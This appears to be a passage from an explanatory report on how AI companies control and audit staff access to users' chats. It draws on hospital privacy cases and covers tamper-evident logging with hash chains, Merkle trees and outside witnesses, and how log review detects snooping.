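Classifiers first score prompts and outputs for harmful content, and other software looks for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. The system may then select a sample of the flagged material for a second check, which an AI model or other software does by default. Microsoft says a person may step in when the automated check's confidence is too low in a complex case or the check isn't available.

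The newest official account of what happens next is a data privacy page whose latest listed change is from 3 October 2025. The human reviewers are authorised Microsoft employees. They can read prompts and outputs only if the system has already flagged them or if they form part of a potentially abusive pattern. The reviewers

- look up individual items by request ID, the number that identifies one call to the model;
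- work on Secure Access Workstations, which are locked-down computers; and
- need just-in-time approval from a team manager.

Microsoft stores flagged prompts in the customer's region and keeps each customer's data logically separate. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also there. Microsoft exempts customers it has approved for modified monitoring from both the storage and the human review.

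Requiring reviewers to look items up by request ID is a strong limit, because it prevents both browsing and searching by name. The rule on patterns is looser, since it could let a reviewer open prompts that no classifier flagged individually. However, reading such prompts is sometimes the only way to recognise an attack, as with Best-of-N jailbreaking.

Microsoft leaves out most of the details needed to judge the approvals, including how long a grant lasts, what the reviewer has to put in the request, how often managers refuse, and whether anyone checks later that the reviewer opened only what the manager had approved. Its description would fit a five-minute grant for one prompt or an eight-hour grant that a manager approves for the whole team each morning. The Microsoft 365 rules are more detailed, but they cover a different service, and we don't know whether Azure OpenAI's reviewers work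 under the same ones.

### When nobody can wait

Waiting for approval can cause problems even when nothing is urgent. An engineer who expects to wait two hours has a reason to ask for a longer grant than she needs, or to keep a copy of a chat so that she won't have to ask again. Having several possible approvers might shorten the wait, but a dishonest engineer could then pick one who never reads the requests. Sending each request to a random approver would prevent this.

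In a few cases, a delay could lead to someone's death. Suppose a reviewer on the night shift finds a message about an attack planned for the morning. She can already read the flagged chat through her case, so the automatic rule hasn't delayed her. But she may need the account's history, and the manager who approves such requests is asleep.

Break-glass access is emergency access that skips normal approval and gets a review afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. At Google, it bypasses the authorisation system completely, and one important use is to repair that system, for instance after a faulty update has locked everyone out. Barrett and colleagues give four guidelines:

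- In general, only the engineers responsible for keeping the service running should be able to use it.
- If it replaces the usual checks on the person and the device, it should work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security.
- The company should monitor every use closely.
- The teams that depend on it should test it regularly.

The night reviewer needs much less access than a bypass like Google's would give her, which would expose 10 million chats to solve a problem with one account. Her authorisation system works, and only the approver is missing. The company could let her open that account's history for an hour and alert two managers as soon as she does.

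A full bypass is also harder to check afterwards. If someone opens an interactive session with a powerful general-purpose tool, the log may record that the session began but not what the person did in it. A skilled insider can easily get around many of the systems meant to record such sessions. Emergency access to chats should therefore go through the normal review tool, which already records each chat a person opens.

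At Google, the person's own team usually reviews emergency access afterwards. A team might go through the past week's uses at its regular meeting, where frequent users have to explain themselves to people who know the work. If the same explanation keeps coming up, the normal tools probably lack something. Barrett and colleagues warn that without such reviews, emergency access can become routine and lose its urgency. Microsoft says that break-glass (emergency) events are rare at Azure but gives no number. It would be useful to publish one.

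### The right to ask

The right to request access can last for years, even when each grant expires after an hour. A Microsoft 365 engineer must have a suitable role before requesting access to customer data, and having that role is a kind of standing permission. If nobody removes old roles, the company will end up with a long list of people who could ask for chats, most of whom no longer have a reason to. Regular access reviews should keep that list short.

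Permissions go out of date mainly because people join, move and leave. Joining is the easiest of these to control, because a new employee starts with no access and has to ask for it. Microsoft requires screening, a background check, training and a manager's approval before anyone gets a service team account, which staff use to work on Microsoft 365. Account holders still can't request customer data until they have applied for a further role.

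People who change teams are a harder case. A reviewer who transfers to sales will soon complain if she can't see the sales figures, but she has no reason to complain that she can still read chats. At Microsoft 365, a transfer in the personnel records puts an expiry date on the person's old eligibility. To keep it, the person has to apply and the new manager has to agree. This seems better than asking the old manager, who may have stopped thinking about that person.

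When someone leaves, Microsoft 365 disables the account on their last day, and it can act faster after a dismissal. This works only if someone records the departure in the personnel system. An AI company that recruits contractors through one firm and pays them through another, as OpenAI reportedly did for Project Lily, may not have them in its own personnel records. It would need the outside firms to report every departure promptly, or it could give contractors accounts that expire each month unless someone renews them.

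Permissions that nobody uses are the easiest to find. At the invented company, a list of engineers who haven't requested a chat in 90 days would include nearly all 160. Some will still need the right to ask, such as the engineer on call at Christmas. But with just-in-time grants, the company can remove that right from the rest with little risk, since anyone who turns out to need it can apply for it again.

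### Who checks, and how often

Two controls in the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, matter most here. AC-2, reproduced in *AC-2 Account Management*, requires organisations to review accounts and to connect account management with the procedures for staff who leave or transfer. AC-6(7) requires them to check whether people still need their privileges and to remove or reassign any they don't need. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces AC-6(7) and marks it for moderate- and high-impact systems.

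Neither NIST control sets a review frequency. NIST leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in, and the US Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025) fill it in with the department's own values. A company could follow NIST's text by reviewing access to chats once every three years, so outsiders learn little from a company's claim to follow NIST until it publishes how often it reviews access.

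Access review schedules vary. The University of Utah has managers and data stewards check their employees' access every four months, using a list that includes former employees who still have elevated access. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of checking high-risk transactions quarterly and read-only access annually. It also suggests a check whenever someone's role changes.

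ISACA's example would be a poor fit for chats. Read-only access is low-risk in an accounting system, where the main danger is that someone moves money. With chats, the harm is that someone reads them, so an AI company should put read-only access in the quarterly group.

If people change jobs evenly through the year, an annual review leaves an outdated permission in place for six months on average, and a review every four months leaves it for two. Removing access automatically when personnel records show a job change can cut this to a day. The periodic review then only has to catch the cases this misses, including people whose work has changed without a change in job title.

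Line managers usually certify access because they know what each member of their team does, but they may not know what a permission called "conv_store_ro_2" allows. The person responsible for the stored chats does know, but has never met most of the people whose access is under review. Utah uses both kinds of reviewer. An AI company could do the same and require both to agree before an engineer keeps the right to request chats.

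### Why managers approve almost everything

These averages apply only if the manager notices the outdated permission, and the research suggests that managers usually don't. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten experts what share of permissions at medium-sized and large organisations was excessive. The average answer was 22.8 percent. The paper contrasts this with an earlier case study of a real organisation, where reviewers revoked only 1.2 percent.

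In a list of 1,000 permissions, this would mean that 228 were excessive and the managers removed at most 12 of them. At that rate, an outdated permission would remain for about 19 reviews on average, or nearly five years if reviews are quarterly. The calculation is rough, because the experts were estimating and weren't describing the organisation in the case study. Neither figure comes from an AI company. Even if the experts' estimate was four times too high, the managers would still have missed most of the excessive permissions.

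In earlier interviews about access reviews, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov found that the difficulties included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. In large organisations, hundreds of managers may have to decide on more than 100,000 permissions, according to Baumer and colleagues. Many of those managers don't regard the review as their real job. Some organisations run reviews quarterly when the rules require only one a year, in the hope that enough people will take part in at least one.

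Managers also have an incentive to approve access. A manager who wrongly removes a permission will hear from an annoyed employee within hours, but will probably never hear about one wrongly kept, because most unused permissions do no harm. Approval is therefore often safer for the manager but riskier for the users whose chats the employee can read.

Baumer and colleagues tested whether the design of the review form could change this. They asked 102 university students to review staff permissions in an invented marketing department. The form had "accept" preselected for one group, "reject" for another and nothing for the third. The preselected choice significantly changed how much the students revoked, saved time and reduced stress. But Baumer and colleagues concluded that improving the overall quality of the decisions would require more advanced methods. Leaving every "reject" in place also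 removes permissions that colleagues need, and the students had no real colleagues who might object.

An expiry date has much the same effect as a preselected "reject". If an engineer's right to request chats expired every six months unless her manager renewed it, she would lose access if the manager ignored the renewal email. Removing access by mistake would do little harm, because she could apply again the next time she had a bug to fix. Managers might still click "renew all", so the form should show when each person last used the permission and renew only the people the manager selects individually.

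### The Barreiro hospital

On 17 July 2018, Portugal's data protection authority fined the hospital of Barreiro, near Lisbon, €400,000 under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. IAPP's *First GDPR fine in Portugal issued against hospital for three violations* reports that the hospital had 985 users with the profile "doctor" but only 296 doctors in its personnel records. So at least 689 of the profiles, or 70 percent, didn't belong to anyone the hospital then listed as a doctor.

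Some of the profiles were left over from doctors who no longer worked at the hospital. Others apparently belonged to psychologists, dietitians and other staff who had never been doctors, and these false profiles gave them access to patients' data, according to press reports summarised in Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement*. The hospital had only 18 inactive accounts and had last deactivated one in November 2016, about 20 months before the fine. Garrigues' *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal* adds that the hospital had no internal rules for creating or deleting accounts.

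Comparing two totals would have revealed this problem without a manager having to study 985 permissions, and matching the names would have shown which accounts to close. An AI company can run the same check every night by comparing the accounts that can request chats with the lists of current employees and contractors. This catches people who have left, but it misses a reviewer who has moved to sales, because she is still on the employee list.

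The authority fined the hospital only €100,000 for missing security measures, including the surplus accounts, but €300,000 for letting staff see far too many patients' data. Doctors of any specialty could open any patient's file at any time. According to Garrigues, staff should have had only occasional access, with a justification, which is close to a just-in-time grant. Even if the hospital had deleted all 689 surplus profiles, the other 296 would still have given access to every file.

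The hospital said it would contest the fine. Published reports describe no misuse of the surplus profiles, but it might have been hard to trace misuse to a person because so many profiles matched no doctor.

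## What makes an access log tamper-evident?

To trace snooping at the Barreiro hospital, an investigator would have needed a record of who had opened which file, even if every "doctor" profile had belonged to a real doctor. At an AI company, that record is the audit log. It must be detailed enough to settle a dispute, and people who don't run it must be able to tell whether anyone has changed it.

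### What an entry should contain

When a reviewer at the invented company asks for an excerpt from a flagged chat, the review tool might write this entry:

| Field | Example | What it helps an investigator find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry number | 412,077 | Whether an entry is missing |
| Time | 3 March, 14:03:22 | Whether the case was open |
| Person | Reviewer 17 | Who has to explain the access |
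| Device and tool | Laptop 391, review tool | Whether someone else used the account |
| Chat | A random ID | Whose chat it was |
| Extent | Messages 12 to 18 | How much the reviewer could read |
| Case number | 88,213 | Whether the chat belonged to the task |
| Reason code | Possible threat of violence | Whether the stated reason fits the chat |
| Result | Allowed | Whether the system granted the request |

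A reason code is a label from a fixed list that records why a person opened the data. An engineer's log entry should give the grant number instead of a case number, and name whoever approved the grant.

The person field has to identify one individual. If 40 reviewers share a login, the log can't show which of them opened a chat. When a reviewer opens an account's history, the tool should write one entry for each chat, because a single entry marked "history" could cover 200 chats.

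The log should also record refused requests. If a reviewer tries three times to open chats outside her cases, her manager will want to know, even though she hasn't read anything.

The tool should write the log entry before it shows the chat. If it writes the entry afterwards, a crash or a cable pulled out at the right moment can let someone read a chat without leaving a record. The only error that writing first can cause is an entry for a chat that never reached the screen, which does much less harm.

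Web browsers can apply a similar rule to certificates, the digital documents that confirm a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of these certificates. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. A browser can reject any certificate that arrives without this timestamp. An AI company's chat store could likewise withhold a chat until the review tool presents a receipt from the access log.

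The drawback is that staff can't read any chats when the log is down, including a message about an attack planned for the morning. The company therefore needs a second place to write log entries during an outage.

### A nurse's complaint in Finland

The applicant in *I v. Finland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008, was a nurse with HIV who worked in a public hospital's eye clinic and was a patient at its infectious diseases clinic. All the hospital's staff could look up patients' diagnoses in its register. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness.

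In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had opened her record, but the hospital couldn't tell them. Its system kept only the five most recent consultations, identified the unit but not the person, and deleted even that when the file went back to the archives. Any one of these faults could have defeated her complaint. Five routine consultations, for example, would have removed a snooping colleague's visit from the list.

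She hired a private detective and sued the health authority, but lost. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had looked at her record unlawfully. It ordered her to pay the other side's costs.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for her private life. The national courts had expected her to prove what happened, although the hospital's poor records had deprived her of the evidence. She would have been in a better position if the hospital had restricted her file to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened it. The Court awarded her €33,771.80, including €20,000 for costs and expenses, about 16 years after she first became suspicious.

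The Court also held that a right to claim compensation wasn't enough without "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place. So a good log doesn't excuse a company from limiting access. The ruling concerned a state's duties towards a patient in a public hospital and doesn't directly bind an AI company. But a user who suspected a reviewer of snooping would have the same difficulty proving it.

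In March 1998 the hospital changed its register so that it could identify everyone who had opened a record. An earlier log of this kind might have proved the nurse right, or it might have shown that no colleague had opened her file and that the rumour had started some other way. But it could have cleared the staff only if it was complete and nobody had altered it.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32-byte hashes. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who has kept only the hash of a log entry can later check whether the entry has changed.

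A hash chain links the entries together. If X_i is the i-th entry, the chain value after that entry is

C_i = H(C_(i−1) ‖ X_i),

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and C_0 is a fixed starting value. Each value depends on all the entries so far. If an administrator changes entry 3 and leaves everything else alone, C_3 no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

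But the formula contains no secret, so an administrator who controls the whole log can change entry 3 and then recompute C_3 and every value after it. A laptop could do this for a year's 600,000 entries in seconds. The new chain would be internally consistent, and only an old chain value stored out of the administrator's reach could expose the change. If an auditor had written down the final value on 31 December, the auditor could detect any later change to that year's entries.

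### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret to the chain. Their method protects older entries even if an attacker later takes over the machine that keeps the log.

The logging machine starts with a secret key A_1, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing entry j, it computes

Z_j = MAC(A_j, C_j) and A_(j+1) = H(A_j).

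The first formula produces a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key A_j can compute. The second produces the next key, and the machine then permanently deletes the old one.

Suppose an intruder breaks in after entry 500 and finds A_501. They can't work backwards to A_500, because the hash function is impractical to reverse, so they can't produce valid codes for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can recompute all the keys and check every code. If the intruder deletes entries 480 to 500, the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

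Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. It doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, since the intruder can then make the machine record anything. It also depends on the logging machine being trustworthy at the start, because an administrator who copied A_1 on the first day could forge the whole log.

The trusted machine could forge the log too, because it knows the same secret. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) showed how to separate creating a log from verifying it, and how to let the public verify it. An outside auditor could then check a log without being able to forge one.

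Schneier and Kelsey say that if a fast, reliable connection is always available, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. An AI company's computers usually have such a connection, so changing keys are probably most useful during outages. When the main log is unreachable, the review tool could store entries itself, protect them with changing keys and send them later. The night reviewer could then keep working, and a thief who took over her computer at 4 a.m. couldn't alter the entries from an hour earlier without being detected.

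### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A single entry in a hash chain is awkward to check. To prove that entry 1,000 belongs to a chain of 600,000, the company would have to supply all the later entries, which concern other people's chats. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. To build one, the company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left.

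Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash for joining pairs. It multiplies the left number by 7 and the right number by 3, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. This would be useless for security, because anyone could find a different entry with the same hash within minutes, but the proofs work the same way.

Let the hashes of the eight entries be 12, 47, 85, 31, 62, 19, 74 and 23.

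| Entries covered | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 7 × 12 + 3 × 47 = 225 | 25 |
| 3–4 | 7 × 85 + 3 × 31 = 688 | 88 |
| 5–6 | 7 × 62 + 3 × 19 = 491 | 91 |
| 7–8 | 7 × 74 + 3 × 23 = 587 | 87 |
| 1–4 | 7 × 25 + 3 × 88 = 439 | 39 |
| 5–8 | 7 × 91 + 3 × 87 = 898 | 98 |
| 1–8 (root) | 7 × 39 + 3 × 98 = 567 | 67 |

An inclusion proof is a short set of hashes showing that one entry is in a log. Suppose a customer has a copy of entry 6, which records that a reviewer opened her chat, and she already knows that the root is 67. She hashes the entry herself and gets 19. The company sends her three hashes: 62 (entry 5), 87 (entries 7–8) and 39 (entries 1–4). She then calculates

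7 × 62 + 3 × 19 = 491, which gives 91;

7 × 91 + 3 × 87 = 898, which gives 98;

7 × 39 + 3 × 98 = 567, which gives 67.

The result matches the root, so her entry is in the log. If the company had altered the entry in its log, giving it a hash of 55, the root would have been 35. With a real hash function, the company couldn't find three false hashes that made the altered entry lead to 67. The customer learns nothing about the other seven entries beyond a few hashes.

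A consistency proof is a short set of hashes showing that a newer log extends an older one without altering it. Suppose an auditor checked the log when it had only six entries. To build a tree of that size, the log joins the hash of entries 1–4 to the hash of entries 5–6, so the old root was

7 × 39 + 3 × 91 = 546, which gives 46.

The log now has eight entries and the root is 67. The company sends the auditor 39, 91 and 87. The auditor combines 39 and 91 and gets the old root, 46. Then she combines 91 and 87 to get 98, and 39 and 98 to get the new root, 67. Both roots are built from the same 39 and 91, so she knows, without seeing the first six entries, that they must be identical in the two logs.

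A real log must also stop a dishonest operator from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. Laurie and colleagues do this by putting a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them.

### The cost of the proofs

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 20 levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. An inclusion proof for one of the invented company's 600,000 entries therefore needs at most 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, under the limit that Laurie and colleagues give. With a hash chain, a proof for a randomly chosen entry would contain about 300,000 hashes on average, or 9.6 megabytes.

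Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured the difference on a prototype. They recorded four million events from their university department's servers and replayed them 20 times to get a log of 80 million. Proving that a random event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes with their tree and 800 megabytes with a hash chain.

Their prototype could sign and add 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that speed, it would write a year of the invented company's entries in less than six minutes. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 14-gigabyte log itself. At the same ratio, the invented company's tree would grow by about 100 megabytes a year. A company that runs large AI models can easily afford this, so cost is a poor reason to keep a log that administrators can edit without being detected.

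### Signed tree heads and outside witnesses

A Merkle tree has the same weakness as a hash chain. If only the company knows the root, it can change an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original.

The log therefore regularly issues a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the operator's digital signature. Once an outsider has a copy, the company can't deny having issued it. If a later version of the log doesn't match that copy, the outsider has signed evidence of the change.

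As Crosby and Wallach put it, "tamper-evidence requires auditing". If an operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular tree head, it can alter the entries that only this tree head covers undetected.

Tree heads also don't protect entries added since the last signature. If the company signs a tree head each hour, an administrator could remove an entry from 14:03 before 15:00 without contradicting any of them. Receipts can expose the removal, provided the log's administrators can't delete the receipts too. An auditor can request an inclusion proof for each receipt, and there will be no valid proof for an entry that was removed. The proofs for all 600,000 entries would take up at most 384 megabytes, so there is little need to check only a sample.

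A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. Suppose entry 7 in the example records that a manager read a customer's chats. The operator shows the true log, with root 67, to an auditor who compares it with the chat store's activity. It shows the customer a log in which entry 7 is replaced with a harmless one whose hash is 51, which changes the root to 18.

Each log passes its own tests, so the company can give the auditor a valid consistency proof from the old root, 46, to 67, and give the customer a valid one from 46 to 18. The auditor and customer can discover the fraud only by comparing what they received. Two signed tree heads that each cover eight entries but have different roots would prove it.

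Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can get around their checks by showing different people different versions of the log. Their design does not include a solution, so users still have to trust the operator to some extent. One possible solution is gossip, in which users of a log exchange the tree heads they have received. Crosby and Wallach suggest that the operator could also publish its commitments where every auditor will see the same ones.

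A witness is an outside organisation that checks each new tree head against the last one it saw and signs it if the consistency proof is valid. An honest witness will sign only one tree head for a log of eight entries. If the customer and the auditor both require the witness's signature, the company can't satisfy them with different roots. The witness doesn't need to see any log entries, but it learns how many there are, and therefore roughly how many chats the company's staff read.

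If there are three witnesses and everyone requires all three signatures, one honest witness is enough to prevent two versions. Requiring any two signatures would let the log continue when one witness is offline, but a dishonest witness could then sign both versions, and the company could send a different version to each of the two honest witnesses. Both versions would then have two signatures.

The log's timestamps need checking too. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft standard for checking the encryption keys used in messaging, has users check that timestamps never run backwards and that the newest one is close to the time on their own clocks. The same checks on an access log would help against backdated approvals. Suppose an engineer opens a chat on Monday without permission, and on Thursday a manager tries to add an approval dated Monday. The new entry has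 to go at the end of the log, after Wednesday's entries, where a Monday timestamp would be out of order.

### Unaltered, true and complete

People may want assurance that nobody has altered an access log's entries, that the entries are true, and that every access has an entry, but cryptography can provide only the first.

A false entry can have a perfectly valid inclusion proof. If a reviewer reads a chat on a colleague's unlocked laptop, the log will name the colleague. If an engineer invents a bug to justify reading her ex-boyfriend's chats, the tree will preserve her invented reason. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four checks that people may have in mind when they talk about verifying a log:

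1. an entry is in the log;
2. the log has only grown;
3. everyone sees the same entries; and
4. the entries contain no evidence of wrongdoing.

The first three test the operator, while the fourth requires someone who understands the entries and reads them promptly. A witness can help with the second and third without knowing anything about chatbots.

Completeness is even harder to prove, because a proof based on the log alone can show that an entry is present but not that every access has an entry. Consecutive entry numbers don't help, because the system numbers only the entries it receives. Crosby and Wallach's design likewise assumes that the machines reporting events do so correctly at the time.

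Browsers solve much of this problem for website certificates. If they reject unlogged certificates, a fraudster gains little by keeping one out of the log. But a snooping employee gets what she wants by reading the chat, whether or not the access is logged.

An AI company can come closer to the browsers' solution by encrypting each chat and releasing the key only in exchange for a log receipt. An engineer who copied the database would get only unreadable text. The log would record every access that needs a key from that system, but not access by other routes, such as an unencrypted backup.

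Companies sometimes call a log "tamper-proof". The table shows whether that description holds for five things an administrator might do to a Merkle-tree log with an honest outside witness.

| What the administrator does | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Changes an entry from last week | The next consistency proof fails |
| Shows two people different logs | The witness refuses to sign the second version |
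| Deletes the whole log | Everyone can see that it is gone, but the tree heads can't restore it |
| Enters a false reason | The log accepts it |
| Reads a chat from an unencrypted backup | The log stays valid and has no entry for the access |

The log makes the first three of these actions detectable but doesn't physically prevent any of them, so it is tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. It is tamper-evident only for entries covered by a receipt or a tree head that someone else already holds.

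Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can prevent log entries from being deleted. They say this requires hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Commercial "write only" devices offer similar protection, but Crosby and Wallach point out that it depends on the devices working correctly. Printing an entry also doesn't ensure that it is true.

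Anthropic promises that reviewers can't suppress or modify its access log. This is more precise than calling the log "tamper-proof", but it covers only reviewers. It leaves open what the log's administrators can do and whether a customer could check that the promise is kept.

### Separate administrators

An administrator who runs both the chat store and the log can read a chat and then delete the log entry before the next signed tree head. The company should therefore assign the two systems to separate groups, so that no one can both open chats and change the log. Neither group should be able to copy the key that signs the tree heads, so a good place to keep it is a device that produces signatures without revealing the key.

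Several machines can also protect their logs by recording one another's latest chain values in them, as Schneier and Kelsey describe. If a company keeps separate logs in Dublin and Oregon, someone who wants to rewrite the Dublin log undetected has to change the Oregon log as well. This helps most when different people run the two logs, and it adds almost no overhead.

The company also needs a full copy of the log under a different administrator. Without one, an insider facing an investigation could destroy the log. The signed tree heads would still show that 600,000 entries had existed, but not what those entries recorded, so a root hash would have helped the nurse in Finland no more than a list of five consultations.

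### How long to keep the log

The nurse made her complaint almost five years after she first became suspicious. If the hospital had logged every access but kept the entries for only one year, it still couldn't have told her who opened her record in 1992. Chatbot users may take even longer to complain, because most never meet the people who read their chats.

The log has to outlast many of the chats. If an entry disappeared when the user deleted the chat, the deletion could erase evidence that a reviewer had snooped on that user. But keeping every entry forever would create a lasting list of people whose chats a classifier had flagged as possibly dangerous.

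With a Merkle tree, the company can delete the text of an old entry and keep its hash, so the proofs for other entries still work. Crosby and Wallach go further with a method they call safe deletion. The auditors and the company agree on which entries must stay, and the company can later prove that it deleted only other entries. In one test, deleting 98 percent of the events in a log of four million let them remove 95 percent of the tree as well. After such a deletion, the company can no longer produce some of the older proofs, so the auditors need to finish their checks first.

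The hash that remains after an entry's text is deleted can still reveal what the entry said. Log entries are easy to guess, so someone who suspected that reviewer 17 had opened a neighbour's chat on 3 March could hash every likely version of the entry and look for a match. To prevent this, the tool can add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text.

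### Private information in the log

A log entry can reveal private information even if it contains none of the chat. "Possible suicide risk", next to an account name and a date, may be the most private fact in the case. In the nurse's case, an entry that only named the clinic treating her would have given a colleague a strong hint about her illness. The log also contains information about reviewers, including when they work, how fast they are and how often they open distressing material.

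The log should never contain text from the chat, and it should use a random ID in place of a username. The list linking IDs to usernames should be stored elsewhere. Reason codes are safer than free text, since a reviewer in a hurry might type a private detail such as "says her husband hits her". The company can also encrypt the entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry's encryption key depends partly on the entry's type, so the company could let an auditor read entries about engineers' grants but not those about suicide risk.

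Requesting a proof can reveal what the requester is interested in. Laurie and colleagues warn that a browser that requests an inclusion proof directly from a log discloses which website it has been communicating with, and they prefer that the website send the proof. Similarly, customers who ask for a proof about a particular chat tell the company which chat they are worried about. The company could avoid this by automatically sending all customers the proofs for all of their entries.

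Anyone who can search the log by account could learn whose chats the classifiers have flagged, even without opening a chat. Access to the log therefore needs to be tied to a case, limited in time and logged as well.

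## Can checking the log find misuse?

Someone has to read the log to find misuse in it. The invented company's log grows by 600,000 entries a year. Nearly all of them record ordinary work, and the few that record misuse have the same fields and often the same reason codes. Most of the evidence on finding misuse this way comes from hospitals, which have the same problem with logs of access to patients' files.

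### Logs that hardly anyone read

In 2018, dozens of employees at the Haga hospital in The Hague turned out to have looked at a reality TV star's medical file, SmartHealth (2019) reported. The hospital investigated and found that 197 employees had opened the file, 100 of them unlawfully. It later corrected the second figure to 85.

Haga could count them because it recorded every action in its patient files, but it rarely checked those records. The Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine the hospital, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2019), covers the hospital's checks between January and October 2018. Haga checked the log for the star's file on its own initiative and for six other files because patients or employees asked. Its policy required it to check one file every two months.

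The hospital promised to check six random files a year and to review all uses of its break-glass procedure every week. The authority accepted the weekly review but found six files far too few for a hospital with 158,000 first outpatient visits a year. If each visit was by a different patient, a patient's file had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being checked in a given year. The authority says that, in general, random samples and complaints aren't enough, because hospitals must look systematically for signs of misuse.

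Haga objected that the checks were slow because someone had to work out, for each line in the log, whether the person belonged to the patient's treatment team. Haga roughly estimated that the first three of five steps took eight hours, a third to a half of the total, which implies 16 to 24 hours per file. The authority replied that a lack of resources could not justify a violation.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Haga hospital €460,000. A court reduced this to €350,000 in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines. Both amounts also cover Haga's failure to require two-factor login, so they don't show how much of the fine was for neglecting the log. The authority's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2020) imposed a €440,000 fine on a second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, for the same two failures. OLVG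 logged access automatically but did not review the logs often enough, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*.

Keeping a log without checking it can therefore break the law, at least in a Dutch hospital. The authority applied the GDPR's general duty to take appropriate security measures, but interpreted it using a Dutch healthcare standard that calls for regular log reviews. The general duty also applies to AI companies covered by the GDPR, but the healthcare standard does not, so a regulator would have to make a new argument that the duty requires them to review their logs.

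A third Dutch case shows how long misuse can continue in a hospital that does check some files. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) discusses a 2022 judgment against the Bravis hospital. A medical secretary there opened the file of her partner's ex-wife 79 times over four years. The partner wrote a book about the divorce that contained medical details, and the secretary published it. The patient asked to see the log only after that, and it showed the secretary's visits. Bravis was already checking a sample of files by that time and promised to improve its method. The court held the hospital liable for the secretary's conduct and for its own inadequate log checks.

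### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags every entry that meets a stated condition. An AI company could start with these five:

| Condition | What it could catch | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No open case matches the chat | Someone who got around the review tool | Misuse of an assigned chat |
| The reviewer and the user share a surname | A snooping relative | An ex-partner with another surname |
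| The user is a public figure | Curiosity about celebrities | Curiosity about a neighbour |
| More than three people opened the chat | A chat that colleagues are joking about | A lone snooper |
| The person used break-glass access | Someone avoiding the usual approval | Anyone who obtained approval |

The Bravis secretary used the hospital's emergency procedure six times, so an auditor who checked every emergency access would have had six chances to stop her.

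The first rule should produce few false alarms, but the company has to apply it to the chat store's log rather than the review tool's. The review tool already blocks access to any chat without a matching case, so its log should contain no violations. Comparing the chat store's log with the list of cases would reveal an engineer who had connected to the store directly.

The surname rule produces far more false alarms. If 1 in 100 users shares a reviewer's surname, that reviewer will set off about 150 alarms in a year of 15,000 accesses. The rule also requires users' names, so software should make the comparison and show the auditor only that the names matched.

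Hospitals commonly look for misuse by monitoring famous patients' files and by analyzing access manually after a complaint, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011). Neither approach does much for a patient who isn't famous and doesn't suspect anything.

### Random sampling

Suppose the invented company examines a random 2 percent of its log entries. That is 12,000 a year, or 48 every working day. A reviewer who looks improperly once has a 2 percent chance of appearing in the sample. For a reviewer who does it fifty times, the chance that at least one look appears is

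1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent.

For the Bravis secretary's 79 visits it would have been 80 percent.

But the auditor must also recognise a sampled access as improper. If auditors recognise one in four, the chance of catching the reviewer with fifty looks falls to

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.25)⁵⁰ = 0.22, or 22 percent.

The company could test its auditors as it tests its approvers, by adding some deliberately improper accesses to the sample. Without such a test, the company would know how often the evidence would reach an auditor (64 percent of the time) but not how often the auditor would recognize it as misuse.

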